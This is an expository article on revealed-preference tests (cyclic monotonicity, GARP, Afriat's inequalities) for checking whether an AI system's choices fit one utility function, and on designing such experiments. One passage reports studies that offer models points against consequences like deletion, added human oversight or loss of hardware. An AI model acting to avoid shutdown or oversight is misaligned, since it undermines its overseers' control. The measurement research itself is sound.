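# Testing whether an AI system's choices fit a single utility function: cyclic monotonicity and the recovery of utilities

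## What it means for choices to fit one utility function

Revealed preference analysis infers what an agent values from what it chooses. Economists developed it to study shoppers, whose purchases they could record as prices changed, and researchers now apply the same tests to AI systems. When an AI system has made many choices, such as which of two tasks to take on or how to divide a budget between projects, a developer or auditor may want to know whether one set of values explains them all and, if so, what those values are. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says revealed-preference tests are attractive here because they turn vague claims about alignment into restrictions that data can refute. It also warns that the results for language models vary with the prompt, model, version and domain.

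Cyclic monotonicity is one such restriction. An agent's choices are cyclically monotone if reassigning the options it chose in different situations among those situations, around any cycle, never yields a total gain in money, points or whatever payment the agent faced. This condition holds exactly when some utility function, in units of that payment, explains every choice.

### Preferences, utilities and payments

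A preference relation is a ranking of options that is complete (for any two options, one is at least as good as the other) and transitive. Transitivity means, for example, that a system that ranks debugging above translating, and translating above summarising, also ranks debugging above summarising. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for better options, such as 3 for debugging, 2 for translating and 1 for summarising.

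If only the order of those numbers matters, the utility is ordinal, and 300, 2 and 1 would describe the same agent equally well. In a cardinal utility, the sizes of the gaps between options matter too. Measuring those gaps requires a unit, usually a payment, which economists call the numeraire. Suppose that each task earns the system some number of points. Its utility is quasi-linear if it equals the value of the task plus the points, with one point always worth the same. An agent that values debugging at 10 points and translating at 6 will translate only if translating earns at least 4 points more, whether the agent already holds no points or a thousand. If the agent pays for options instead, its utility is the value of the option minus the price.

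A utility function rationalises a set of choices if, in every observed situation, the chosen option has at least as much utility as any other available option. Whether such a function exists depends on the kind of utility allowed. *Revealed cardinal preference* (Sákovics, 2013) gives an example in which a consumer buys good B when A costs 1 and B costs 3, but buys A when A still costs 1 and B costs 2. These choices pass the standard test, the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), even though it seems odd to switch away from B when it becomes cheaper. Under GARP, a purchase reveals that the chosen bundle is at least as good as anything that cost no more, and strictly better than anything that cost less. Choices fail the test if these comparisons form a cycle that includes a strict one. Here the first purchase reveals that B is better than A, and the second reveals nothing about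 B because the consumer may have had less than 2 to spend, so any ordinal utility function that ranks B above A rationalises both choices.

Under quasi-linear utility, the first purchase implies that B is worth at least 2 more than A, and the second implies that B is worth at most 1 more. No pair of values satisfies both, so the choices don't fit a quasi-linear utility, although they do fit an ordinal one.

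Rationalising choices means describing them without specifying the mechanism that produced them. Paul Samuelson, the American economist who started the field, illustrated this with physics in *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970). Physicists find it useful to say that a ball rolls down an inclined plane as if to minimise a certain integral, but, as Samuelson remarked, nobody thinks a falling apple deliberates. Similarly, a language model's choices can fit a utility function even if nothing in the model computes one.

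### Why every test needs a restriction

A test of whether choices fit one utility function must restrict that function, because a constant utility function rationalises every dataset, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. If all options are equally good, then whatever the agent picked was among the best available. Economists usually exclude this case by requiring that more of every good be better, or at least that some slightly different bundle always be better. In a test with payments, it is excluded by requiring that more of the numeraire, such as points, be better. An agent that is indifferent between all tasks must then take whichever task offers more points, so a single refusal of extra points refutes the hypothesis that it is indifferent.

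A second way to fit any set of choices is to let the utility function change from one situation to the next. If each situation has its own function, with a 1 for the option the agent took and a 0 for the rest, every choice maximises utility. A less obvious version keeps the function fixed but splits each option into several. If "debugging, listed first" and "debugging, listed second" count as different options, each with its own value, then a system that always picks the first item on the list also fits perfectly. The restriction therefore has to specify which options count as the same. With a language model, the test's result depends heavily on that decision, because every detail of the wording is part of the input.

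By the early 1930s, according to Samuelson, economists who held that people maximise utility could not say what utility was, except that people would not have acted as they did unless doing so maximised their satisfaction. He thought the theory was close to a "sterile tautology" and set out to find what it ruled out.

A restriction on how choices can vary lets an observer predict choices not yet seen. Samuelson gives the example of a firm that buys ninety-nine inputs. An observer could record ninety-nine demand functions, each depending on ninety-nine prices. If the firm maximises profit, however, all of these functions derive from a single one, so they constrain each other in ways that are not obvious from inspection. Suppose that a rise in the price of fertiliser alone makes the firm buy more caviar. Then a rise in the price of caviar alone will make it buy more fertiliser, and the observer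 can predict this without ever having seen the price of caviar change. Similarly, an auditor who could recover one utility function from an AI system would hope to use a few hundred observed choices to forecast choices the system has not yet faced.

In one case between a fixed utility and one that changes freely, the values of the options stay fixed but the value of money varies between purchases. Sákovics's odd consumer then becomes rational again, provided that money was worth at least twice as much on the second occasion as on the first. More generally, Sákovics proves that quasi-linear utility with a variable value of money rationalises exactly the same purchases as the ordinary model with a budget. So cyclic monotonicity is stricter than GARP because it requires a unit of payment always to be worth the same.

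For human consumers, Sákovics defends that demand by pointing to lifetime wealth. An extra dollar today adds very little to a person's total future spending, so its value hardly changes from week to week. This argument does not apply to a language model that handles each prompt separately and has no future spending to plan for. A tester has to assume, without a similar argument, that points have value to the system and that this value stays constant. If the system's choices fail the test, the cause may be that assumption rather than how the system values the options.

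### How a language model emits a choice

The theory is about an agent that picks an option. A language model produces text, so whoever runs the test has to decide which feature of the text counts as the choice.

The model receives a prompt and extends it one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. With logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ and a positive number $T$, the temperature, token $i$ has probability

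$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

and a sampling program draws the next token accordingly. Suppose that the prompt describes two tasks, labels them A and B and asks for one letter, and that only the two labels have any appreciable probability. If the logit of A is 2 and that of B is 1, then at temperature 1 the model answers A about 73% of the time. At temperature 0.5 the share rises to 88%, at temperature 2 it falls to 62%, and as the temperature approaches zero the model answers A every time. The logits are the same throughout. A tester may thus record a single sampled answer, the most likely answer, or the choice probabilities themselves, meaning the shares with which the model picks each option when the same situation recurs, and these are different data that call for different tests.

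*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) makes some textbook axioms measurable by treating the probabilities of the option labels, read from the logits, as choice probabilities. Perfect completeness means that the model puts no weight on any token other than the labels, so a model that begins a refusal one time in five is incomplete to that extent. If a model is indifferent between two options and has no bias towards the one listed first, each label should receive a probability of one half. Nothing about how language models work guarantees these properties. The paper treats its axioms as restrictions to evaluate, and I think this is the only way to treat them, since the logits depend on the whole prompt and the network has no separate place for an option's value.

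Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The logits at the final letter then give the probability of A after that particular reasoning, so the tester has to run the prompt many times to estimate the overall choice probability. Repeated runs are also necessary when a provider does not expose the logits. The tester can present exactly the same situation a thousand times without the model remembering earlier rounds, which is impossible with a person.

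### From Samuelson to Brown and Calsamiglia

Samuelson published the first version of revealed preference in 1938. By his own account, he realised during an argument with one of his teachers that an investigator could refute the hypothesis of maximising behaviour from just two observed situations. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, a shopper who buys one bundle when another is cheaper should not buy the other when the first is cheaper. Samuelson conjectured that ruling out longer cycles would suffice to guarantee maximising behaviour for any number of goods, but he failed to prove it and left it out of the published paper. Hendrik Houthakker proved it in 1950.

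Both men assumed that the observer knows what the consumer would buy at every possible price, but nobody has such data. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, credit Sydney Afriat with extending the theory to a finite list of observations in 1967. Afriat showed that a finite list of prices and purchases fits some utility function under which the consumer is never satiated if and only if it satisfies the condition that Hal Varian named GARP in 1982. If any such function fits, then so does one that is continuous, increasing and concave, which means that extra units never add more utility than earlier ones did. So when budgets are linear, no finite record of purchases can show that a consumer's utility function lacks these properties.

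Cyclic monotonicity comes from pure mathematics. In *Characterization of the Subdifferentials of Convex Functions*, Rockafellar (1966) proved that a collection of points, each with a slope attached, can belong to a single convex (bowl-shaped) function exactly when the collection is cyclically monotone. He explained the condition heuristically as a discrete substitute for two facts: a smooth convex function never curves downwards, and anyone who walks round a closed loop on a surface ends at the height where they began. When the points lie on a line, it is enough that the slopes never fall from left to right. In two or more dimensions, checking pairs of points is not enough, and longer cycles must be checked too.

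The connection with choice is short. An agent with quasi-linear utility buys more of a good until one further unit is worth just its price. The prices are then the slopes of its utility function at the quantities it bought, and a record of purchases is a list of points with slopes attached. (Utility is dome-shaped where Rockafellar's functions are bowl-shaped, so the signs flip.)

Jean-Charles Rochet applied the idea to a related problem in *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context* (1987). A planner has a rule that assigns an action to each type of agent, and wants to know whether some scheme of payments would lead every agent to follow it willingly. Rochet found the necessary and sufficient condition and noted the analogy with revealed preference. As in Rockafellar's work, monotonicity is enough in one dimension but not in several. Rochet's setting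 is closer to AI testing than the shopper's is, because the actions can be tasks or answers, not only quantities of goods.

*The Strong Law of Demand* (Brown and Calsamiglia, 2003) showed that a consumer's demand function comes from quasi-linear utility if and only if it is cyclically monotone. It also connected this result to Afriat's theorem, which assigns each observation a utility level and a value of money. On finite data, cyclic monotonicity is the special case in which the value of money is the same in every observation. *The Nonparametric Approach to Applied Welfare Analysis* (Brown and Calsamiglia, 2007) concluded that when the conditions hold, consumer surplus, the gap between what a purchase is worth to the buyer and what it costs, is a valid measure of welfare. According to Dziewulski and colleagues, Martin Browning had arrived at the same condition in 1989 for a consumer who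 adds up utility over successive periods.

*The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem* (2026) gives the ordinal counterpart of cyclic monotonicity. This counterpart forbids only cycles in which every step is strict, so it is weaker than GARP. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) applies cyclic monotonicity to the choice probabilities of language models whose beliefs vary. When the world can be in only two states, the condition requires only that a single quantity never fall as the belief in one state rises, as in the one-dimensional case.

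### Whether a utility fits, and which one

An auditor with a record of choices needs to know whether any utility function of the stated kind fits all of them and, if one does, how precisely the choices determine it. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, separates these questions for an adversary's radar that adapts its settings to the targets it tracks. The observer manoeuvres a drone, watches how the radar responds, and first tests whether the responses maximise any utility. It makes sense to estimate the utility and predict the radar's next response only if they do.

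The estimate is a set of functions, in Krishnamurthy's case partly because his utilities are ordinal, so any increasing transformation of a function that fits also fits. He considers a single best estimate useless. Quasi-linear utility removes most of this freedom. Once the value of a point is set at one, adding the same constant to every option's value changes nothing, but stretching the gaps between options does. Rockafellar proved a strong version of this for complete data. If no further pair of point and slope can be added to the collection without breaking cyclic monotonicity, then, under mild technical conditions, the convex function behind it is unique up to an additive constant.

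Real records are never complete in that sense. Suppose the system from the earlier example debugs when translating earns 3 points more and translates when it earns 5 points more. These choices fit a single utility function, and they imply that debugging is worth between 3 and 5 points more than translating. Every value in that range fits the record equally well, and the utility functions with these values make up the identified set. A record of a single choice always passes the test, but its identified set is very large.

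## Choosing the hypothesis and deriving the test

A tester has to choose a hypothesis about what the agent maximises before choosing a test, because each hypothesis implies its own condition on the choices. The usual hypothesis for cyclic monotonicity is quasi-linear utility, from which the inequality follows in a few lines.

### From quasi-linear utility to an inequality

Suppose a tester observes an agent in several situations. In situation $t$ the prices are $p^t$ and the agent chooses the bundle $x^t$. Both are lists with one number per good, and the bundle's cost, $p^t\cdot x^t$, is the sum of each price times the quantity bought. If the agent picks one option out of several, such as a task, $x^t$ has a 1 for that option and a 0 for the rest. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) uses this encoding to bring such choices into the same framework.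 A payment to the agent counts as a negative price.

If utility is quasi-linear, $x^t$ maximises $U(x)-p^t\cdot x$. In particular, it does at least as well as $x^s$, the bundle that the agent chose in some other situation $s$:

$$U(x^t)-p^t\cdot x^t \;\ge\; U(x^s)-p^t\cdot x^s .$$

Rearranging gives

$$p^t\cdot(x^t-x^s)\;\le\; U(x^t)-U(x^s).$$

On the left is the extra amount the agent paid to have $x^t$ instead of $x^s$, and on the right is how much more it values $x^t$. Now take any cycle of situations $t_1,t_2,\dots,t_K$ that returns to its start, so that $t_{K+1}=t_1$. Write this comparison for each step and add them up. Every utility on the right appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the right-hand side adds up to zero:

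$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} p^{t_k}\cdot\left(x^{t_k}-x^{t_{k+1}}\right)\;\le\;0 .$$

This is cyclic monotonicity. The tester cannot observe $U$, but it has cancelled, and only prices and choices remain.

Each step assumes that the agent could have bought the other bundle at the current prices. If a system had too few points to buy $x^s$, we can't infer anything about its values from the fact that it didn't. *A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences* (Castillo and Freer, 2021) rules this case out by letting the agent's money go below zero, as if it could always borrow. A test that pays the system for its choices avoids the problem because the system never has to spend anything.

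Here is a case with payments. A system chooses one of three tasks, in three situations that differ only in the points on offer.

| Situation | Debugging pays | Translating pays | Summarising pays | The system picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | debugging |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 | translating |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 | summarising |

The system earns 4 + 4 + 6 = 14 points. If it had translated in situation 1, summarised in situation 2 and debugged in situation 3, it would have earned 15 for the same three tasks. The record therefore violates cyclic monotonicity, although swapping the tasks between any two situations would not have earned the system more. The choice in situation 1 implies that debugging is worth at least 2 points more than translating, and the choice in situation 2 implies that translating is worth at least 2 more than summarising. Together, these make debugging worth at least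 4 more than summarising, but the choice in situation 3 implies that it is worth at most 3 more.

With a finite number of options, checking pairs would be enough if the tester knew the system's choice at every combination of payments in a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points). Rochet (2024), in *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years*, credits Saks and Yu with this result. A real test covers only a finite number of payment combinations, so it has to check longer cycles too.

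### Building a utility function when no cycle fails

The derivation shows that an agent with quasi-linear utility always passes the test. Rochet calls the converse, that a utility function exists for any record that passes, "much less obvious". Sákovics proves the converse by constructing the function, and the three tasks can illustrate the construction.

If debugging earned 1 point in situation 3 instead of 3, the best reassignment would earn 13 points, less than the 14 the system earned, and the record would pass. We can then set the value of debugging to 0 and work out the others. In situation 1 the system turned down translating, which would have earned 2 more points, so translating can be worth at most −2. In situation 2 it turned down summarising, which would have earned 2 more points than translating, so summarising can be worth at most −4. Situation 1 also limits summarising directly,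 to at most 0, but the lower limit applies. In general, each option's value is the lowest limit that any chain of comparisons from the starting option imposes on it. The values 0, −2 and −4 explain all three choices, with ties in situations 1 and 2.

Continuing the chain back to debugging shows why cyclic monotonicity is needed. In situation 3, debugging paid 5 points less than summarising and the system summarised, so debugging is worth at most −4 + 5 = 1, which is consistent with its value of 0. With the original payment, the limit would be −4 + 3 = −1, which contradicts that value. A second trip round the cycle would lower the limit to −2 and a third to −3, so there would be no lowest limit. Cyclic monotonicity holds exactly when no trip round a cycle lowers a limit. Castillo and Freer describe the same construction as finding shortest paths in a network whose nodes are the situations,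 a problem with fast algorithms.

For bundles that the agent never chose, Sákovics uses

$$U(x)=\min_t\left\{U(x^t)+p^t\cdot(x-x^t)\right\}.$$

Each observation limits how good the unchosen bundle can be, since the agent could have bought it and did not, and the formula takes the tightest limit. When prices are positive, a function built this way is continuous, increasing and concave, so requiring these properties does not make the test stricter. Lanier and colleagues point this out, and Afriat had found the same for GARP. Requiring concavity can make the test stricter when the total price is not proportional to the quantity bought. Castillo and Freer give examples of choices from such budgets that fit a quasi-linear utility but no concave one.

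### Afriat's inequalities and GARP

The ordinary hypothesis is weaker. The agent has a budget in each situation and picks the best bundle it can afford, and the size of the budget may change from one situation to the next. By Afriat's theorem, a record satisfies GARP, and so fits this hypothesis with a utility function under which more is better, exactly when there are numbers $u^t$ and strictly positive numbers $\lambda^t$ such that

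$$u^s\;\le\;u^t+\lambda^t\,p^t\cdot(x^s-x^t)\qquad\text{for all } s \text{ and } t .$$

Here $u^t$ is the utility of the bundle chosen in situation $t$, and $\lambda^t$ is the value of one more unit of money there. Krishnamurthy derives the inequalities for a smooth, concave utility function. At the best affordable bundle, the slope of the utility function in each good is $\lambda^t$ times the good's price. A concave function never rises above a flat surface that touches it at $x^t$, and the right-hand side of the inequality is the height of that surface at $x^s$.

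The inequalities imply GARP. Suppose that, round some cycle, each next bundle cost no more than the one the agent bought. Then $u$ cannot rise from one bundle to the next. If any next bundle cost strictly less, $u$ would fall at that step, and the first bundle's $u$ would have to be lower than itself by the end of the cycle. For the converse, Dziewulski and colleagues assign the numbers one situation at a time, starting with the most preferred bundles. Each later bundle gets a $u$ low enough to satisfy the inequalities of the situations before it. Its $\lambda$ must then be large enough for the extra cost of each better bundle to outweigh the gain in utility, which explains why the agent did not buy it. Such a $\lambda$ always exists because, under GARP, every better bundle cost more than the agent spent.

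Cyclic monotonicity requires every $\lambda^t$ to equal 1. (Any other constant would do, since the tester could divide all the utilities by it.) It therefore implies GARP. This also follows directly, because in a cycle that violates GARP, the agent never paid less than the next bundle would have cost and at least once paid more, so the sum is positive, which violates cyclic monotonicity.

The reverse does not hold, as Sákovics's consumer showed. The same can happen when an AI agent buys hours of computing time and database searches. At prices of 2 points per hour and 1 per search, it buys 4 hours and 2 searches. When both cost 1 point, it buys one of each. In symbols, $p^1=(2,1)$, $x^1=(4,2)$, $p^2=(1,1)$ and $x^2=(1,1)$. The larger bundle costs 10 points at the first prices and 6 at the second, and the smaller costs 3 and 2. The first purchase reveals that the larger bundle is better. The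 second reveals nothing about the larger bundle, which cost 6 when the agent spent only 2, so GARP holds. The cycle sum, however, is

$$p^1\cdot(x^1-x^2)+p^2\cdot(x^2-x^1)=(10-3)+(2-6)=3,$$

which is a violation. If a point always has the same value, the first choice implies that the larger bundle is worth at least 7 points more than the smaller one, and the second implies that it is worth at most 4 more.

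The agent may have had more to spend in the first situation. Suppose that each hour adds 2 to its utility, the first search adds 2 and every further search adds 1. Buying 4 hours and 2 searches gives it a utility of 11, the highest it can reach with 10 points at the first prices. Buying 1 hour and 1 search gives it a utility of 4, the highest it can reach with 2 points at the second prices. The same utility function therefore explains both purchases. So a failure of cyclic monotonicity rules out only utility functions in which the numeraire has a fixed value.

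Afriat's inequalities also show how much the value of a point must have changed. In this example $7\lambda^1\le u^1-u^2\le 4\lambda^2$, so a point must have been worth at least 75% more in the second situation. Sákovics suggests that a tester could allow the value of money to vary by a limited amount, for instance 20%, which is about the annual interest rate on credit card debt. The example would fail that test too.

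The two conditions also differ in whether the units of prices matter. GARP compares costs only within a situation, so multiplying all of a situation's prices by the same number does not affect it. Krishnamurthy therefore sets every budget to 1. The same rescaling can hide a violation of cyclic monotonicity. In the example, it changes the prices to (0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) and the cycle sum to −1.3, so the violation disappears. Testing cyclic monotonicity therefore requires the original prices, in one common unit.

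### When the value of a point varies

A failure need not mean that anything changed between the situations. In a model by Deb, Kitamura, Quah and Stoye, which Dziewulski and colleagues survey, the agent has no budget but dislikes spending, and the dislike need not grow in proportion to the amount. Quasi-linear utility is the special case in which every point spent counts the same. Choices fit the general model if they reveal no cycle of preferences among prices. Prices A are revealed to be better than prices B if the bundle the agent bought at B would have cost no more at A. In the example, the second prices are revealed to be better than the first, because the larger bundle costs 6 instead of 10. The choices don't reveal the opposite, because the smaller bundle would have cost 3 at the first prices instead of 2. So the choices also fit a single, fixed attitude to spending, as long as the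 dislike is not proportional to the amount spent.

When options come in whole units, as tasks usually do, an agent can violate GARP even though it maximizes utility. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example in which two goods are equally valuable and the agent can afford only one unit in total. One good costs 3 and the other 2, and later the prices are reversed. If the agent buys the more expensive good both times, it violates GARP, yet it gets the highest utility available each time because the money it could have saved had no other use. GARP becomes a valid test again if the agent can spend leftover money on some divisible good, even one that the tester does not observe.

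The number $\lambda^t$ is then the amount of that other good that one point buys. A constant $\lambda$ means that leftover points always buy the same amount of something the agent values. The tester has some control over this, since they can state in every prompt what the points are for and give the same exchange rate. If the tester says in one prompt that points buy computing time but presents them in another only as a score, the value of the numeraire has changed, and a failure would be unsurprising.

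*Revealed Invariant Preference* (Caradonna and Chambers, 2024) treats quasi-linearity as an invariance, meaning that adding the same amount of the numeraire to both options never reverses the preference between them. A tester can check this separately by offering the same two tasks again with 100 points added to each. If the system switches its choice, points do not have a fixed value for it, and cyclic monotonicity is the wrong test of how it values the tasks.

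### Additive utility over periods

Cyclic monotonicity also characterises an agent that plans ahead. Under this hypothesis the agent has one budget for all periods and chooses the whole sequence of bundles to maximise $\sum_t U(x^t)$, with the same $U$ in every period. Reassigning the bundles among the periods leaves this total unchanged, because the same utilities are added in a different order. If a reassignment cost less, the agent could have had the same total utility with money left over, so its plan was not the best one. In the two-situation example, the agent spent 12 points, but buying the small bundle at the first prices and the large one at the second would have cost 9. Having more to spend in the first period does not reconcile these choices with the hypothesis, since the agent could have moved the money to the second.

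Lanier and colleagues show that the additive and quasi-linear hypotheses fit exactly the same records. But under the additive hypothesis, doubling $U$ leaves the best plan unchanged, so only the ratios between utility gaps have meaning. Under quasi-linear utility, the gaps are measured in points, so their sizes also have meaning.

Economists have applied the additive version to whole economies. Deaton (1986), in *Life-Cycle Models of Consumption*, applied an early form of Martin Browning's test to American data for 1954 to 1984, treating the country as a single person with a lifetime plan. When the interest rate after tax and inflation is negative, future consumption is expensive and the planner should consume less next year than this year. Consumption grew in every year except 1974, even though the rate was negative through most of the 1970s. It moved in the predicted direction in only 15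 of the 31 years. Impatience could not explain this, because an impatient planner would have even less reason to let consumption grow. Browning (1989), in *A Nonparametric Test of the Life-Cycle Rational Expectations Hypothesis*, found that British, American and Canadian data fail the test over the whole post-war period, although long stretches within it pass.

Deaton blamed the assumption of a single consumer, not the theory of planning. Even if people consume more as they age, the old die and young people who consume less replace them, so total consumption need not follow the pattern of any individual plan. A record of an AI system's choices can have the same problem. If the provider updates the model during the test, or sends some prompts to a different model, the record mixes several agents in changing proportions. It may then fail the test even if each agent has a stable utility function.

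### Matching the hypothesis to the system

Quasi-linear utility suits a system that handles each prompt separately and trades options against a payment it keeps. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) chose it in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* for language models that estimate what a user would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In their model, each item may have any dollar value, and the utility of an offer is that value minus the listed price. They note that even a good fit would cover only the items and prompts they tested.

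If each prompt comes with its own budget and unspent points expire, there is little reason to assume quasi-linear utility, because the system gains nothing by saving. The ordinary hypothesis and GARP are then more appropriate, provided that the system can spend the whole budget on something it values. The additive hypothesis fits an agent that manages one budget over a long job, such as an allowance for computing time that it may use at any stage. It does not fit a model that cannot remember earlier prompts or move money between them. Browning's version assumes that the agent knows all future prices, so a tester would have to list them before the first choice.

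Requiring a fixed value of money makes a moderate difference for people. Castillo and Freer offered each of 65 students 20 menus of ten contracts, each contract a number of data-entry tasks for a stated payment. They then drew one menu at random and carried out the student's choice from it. With some allowance for mistakes, 76% of the students made choices that fitted an ordinary utility function, and 66% made choices that fitted a quasi-linear one, in which money has a fixed value. Eleven students chose the same number of tasks every time, which fits either hypothesis.

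When the record consists of purchases, it makes sense to check GARP as well as cyclic monotonicity. A record that fails both counts against any utility function under which more is better. Failing only cyclic monotonicity suggests that the marginal value of the numeraire may not be constant.

| Hypothesis | Condition | What a failure rules out | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary utility with a budget in each situation | GARP | Any utility function under which more is better, if leftover money has a use | How large the gaps between options are, and whether the value of money changed |
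| Quasi-linear utility | Cyclic monotonicity | A utility function with a fixed value of the numeraire; an ordinary one may still fit | Which of the utility functions in the identified set is the agent's, and whether it holds for new prompts |
| Additive utility over periods, with one budget | Cyclic monotonicity, with all prices in one common unit | A single plan with the same utility function in every period and prices known in advance | The scale of the utility function, and whether the agent planned at all |

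## Designing the choices and running the test

To test an AI system for cyclic monotonicity, a tester fixes a list of options, chooses a numeraire, offers the options with payments that vary between situations, and records what the system picks. The tester then turns the record into a graph and searches it for a violating cycle. For a few dozen tasks, a computer can finish this search in well under a second. The design takes much longer, mainly because it is hard to find a payment that an AI system values.

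### Fixing the options

Each option needs the same description in every situation, so that only the payments differ. *Social Priors* (2026) measured language models' preferences among 60 tasks, half creative and half tedious. Each task came in several versions that differed only in who would benefit, such as a user who needed the result, a third party, or nobody. A tester who treats these versions as one option assumes that the model doesn't care who benefits, and a violation may show only that this assumption is wrong. If the tester treats them as separate options, the test needs many more choices to link them all.

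The models could also opt out, and *Social Priors* set the utility of opting out to zero. Opting out is also useful in a test that uses points, because it lets us define a task's value as the number of points the system would give up to do the task rather than do nothing.

Choosing from a short menu is easier than dividing a budget. Cosaert and Demuynck (2013), in *Revealed preference theory for finite choice sets*, describe an experiment in which 100 business students repeatedly divided a budget between eight goods. Although a computer warned them, 47 left more than 1% of the money unspent and four overspent by more than 1%. A menu of ready-made options prevents such mistakes, which could otherwise look like inconsistent preferences.

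But with short menus of bundles, GARP is no longer the right test for every kind of utility function. Suppose an agent can use computing hours and database searches only in pairs. It may pick two of each even though the menu also offers two hours and three searches, because the third search is useless. This choice rules out every utility function in which more of any good is strictly better, but not those in which more is merely never worse. Cosaert and Demuynck derive separate conditions for these two cases, and others for concave utility functions.

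If every option on the menu carries a payment, this problem mostly disappears. The tester then has to assume only that more of the numeraire is better, and the options themselves can have any values. If an option is missing from a menu, the tester gets no comparison with it in that situation. But the menus have to overlap enough to form cycles. If the tester only offers A with B and B with C, no cycle can connect all three.

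### Does the system value the payment?

A test of cyclic monotonicity cannot show whether a system values the numeraire. Suppose a system ignores points and always picks the highest task on a fixed ranking. Its choices always favor higher-ranked tasks over lower-ranked ones, so they never form a cycle, and the system passes the test however many points each task offers. If it chose debugging when translating offered 50 more points, the tester would conclude that it values debugging at least 50 points more than translating, even though it places no value on points.

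The tester therefore has to check separately that payments affect choices. One check is to put the same task on the menu twice, once for 5 points and once for 8. Another is to raise the payment for an unpopular task in steps. A system that values the payment should eventually switch to that task and not switch back.

**Points** are easy to vary, but a language model has no use for them unless the prompt provides one. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) used a game that told the model to maximise points. The model picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points, but picking 3 also brought a penalty described as pain. In *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck replaced the pain with consequences such as deletion, more human oversight or a loss of computing hardware. They kept the instruction to maximise points, so a model that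 always picks 3 may just be following that instruction. They found no detectable trade-off in 26 of 48 combinations of model and consequence.

One of their controls, setting the intensity of the consequence to zero in some runs, is worth copying. If a model still avoids 3 in those runs, it is reacting to a word like "deletion" and not to the outcome. But the game can't test cyclic monotonicity as it stands. Each number always earns the same points, so reassigning the choices never changes the total and every record passes.

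Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, let Anthropic's models explore a virtual environment freely before adding costs and rewards. Its four rooms held messages on different themes, including coding problems, criticism and the model's favourite topics. The free phase gives a baseline for measuring how much the costs and rewards change the model's behaviour. They assume that the model's behaviour reflects its preferences and not, for example, a tendency to please people. A test with points relies on a similar assumption, which would fail if the model took earning rewards to be its assignment.

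Promising money to the model itself does change its choices. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) had five older models choose between pairs of tasks, and added a line to one task in each pair promising a $1,000 reward for completing it. The models picked that task 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% without the line. The share ranged from 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 95% for a small Mistral model.

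Some of this effect may come from adding any line at all and not from the money, since a threat of punishment also raised the average share, to 62%. The content matters too, because a line calling the task futile cut the share to 12.5%. A tester could separate the effect of the money from that of the added line by promising $0 in the same words. Even then, testing a single amount can't show whether $2,000 is worth twice as much to the model as $1,000, which quasi-linear utility requires.

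**Money for the user** has a purpose that an assistant is trained to care about. In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), a model decides on a user's behalf whether to accept an inconvenience, such as a longer wait or a painful electric shock, for a sum in euros, and both the inconvenience and the sum vary. The resulting utility function describes what the model treats as good for the user. An auditor of an assistant may want to know this, but it is weak evidence of what the model itself prefers.

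Offering one inconvenience at a time is also a weak test. The system can only accept or refuse each offer, so the only possible violation is to accept an inconvenience for one sum and refuse it for a larger one. To test longer cycles, the tester has to put two or more inconveniences on the same menu, each with its own payment.

Choosing a **task length** has a real consequence because the system then has to do the work. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task and then do the one they chose. The longer version had twice as many items, such as 10 temperatures to convert instead of 5, or 160 instead of 80. The models picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. So an extra item does not have the same value in every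 task, which makes length a poor numeraire.

A better design might attach the same chore to every option, in varying amounts. The system could choose between debugging followed by 40 temperature conversions and translating followed by 20. The tester would still have to check that the system avoids extra conversions, and that ten more matter as much after 80 as after 20. It is also unclear how far such choices reflect anything the system would work for. Wang and colleagues cite an attempt to use models' preferences as incentives, which had no reliable effect on performance.

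**Stated dollar amounts** avoid the need to infer values from choices. Ford and colleagues ask the model what a user would pay for each item. In separate prompts, they ask how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the user indifferent between it and another. Suppose the model values a \$250 flight at \$300 and a \$240 flight at \$260. The user would gain \$50 from the first and \$20 from the second, so the second would have to become \$30 cheaper to be as good.

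Such answers give the exact size of each gap, whereas a choice only sets a bound on it. They must therefore meet a stricter condition, that the gaps add up to zero around any cycle. Ford and colleagues found persistent disagreement across six models, particularly between the two kinds of question. However, the model's answers have no consequences, so they are evidence about its judgements rather than about what it would choose.

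| Numeraire | Who gains from it | A check that answers respond to it |
|---|---|---|
| Points | Nobody, unless points buy something | Leave out the instruction to maximise points and offer the same task for 5 and for 8 |
| Money for the user | The user | Offer nothing for a real inconvenience, then a generous sum |
| Task length | The system, if it prefers less work | Attach 20 or 40 items of the same chore to the same task |
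| Stated dollar amounts | The person described in the prompt | Raise one listed price by \$50 and see whether the stated gap moves by \$50 |

I would start with a common chore if the question is about the system's own preferences, and with money for the user if it is about the system's judgement on someone's behalf. Points are more convenient, but results in points are hard to interpret when the prompt has told the system to treat them as valuable.

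### Varying the payments and recording the choices

The payments have to vary enough for the system to pick different tasks in different situations. If it picks the same task every time, it passes automatically. A tester can run a pilot to find roughly where the system switches between each pair of tasks, then fix a final set of situations with payments near those points. This raises the power of the test by giving inconsistent choices more chances to show up.

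The payments for different tasks should also vary independently. If only the payment for debugging changes, the test only requires that the system never drops debugging when it pays more. The system could switch back and forth between translating and summarising and still pass.

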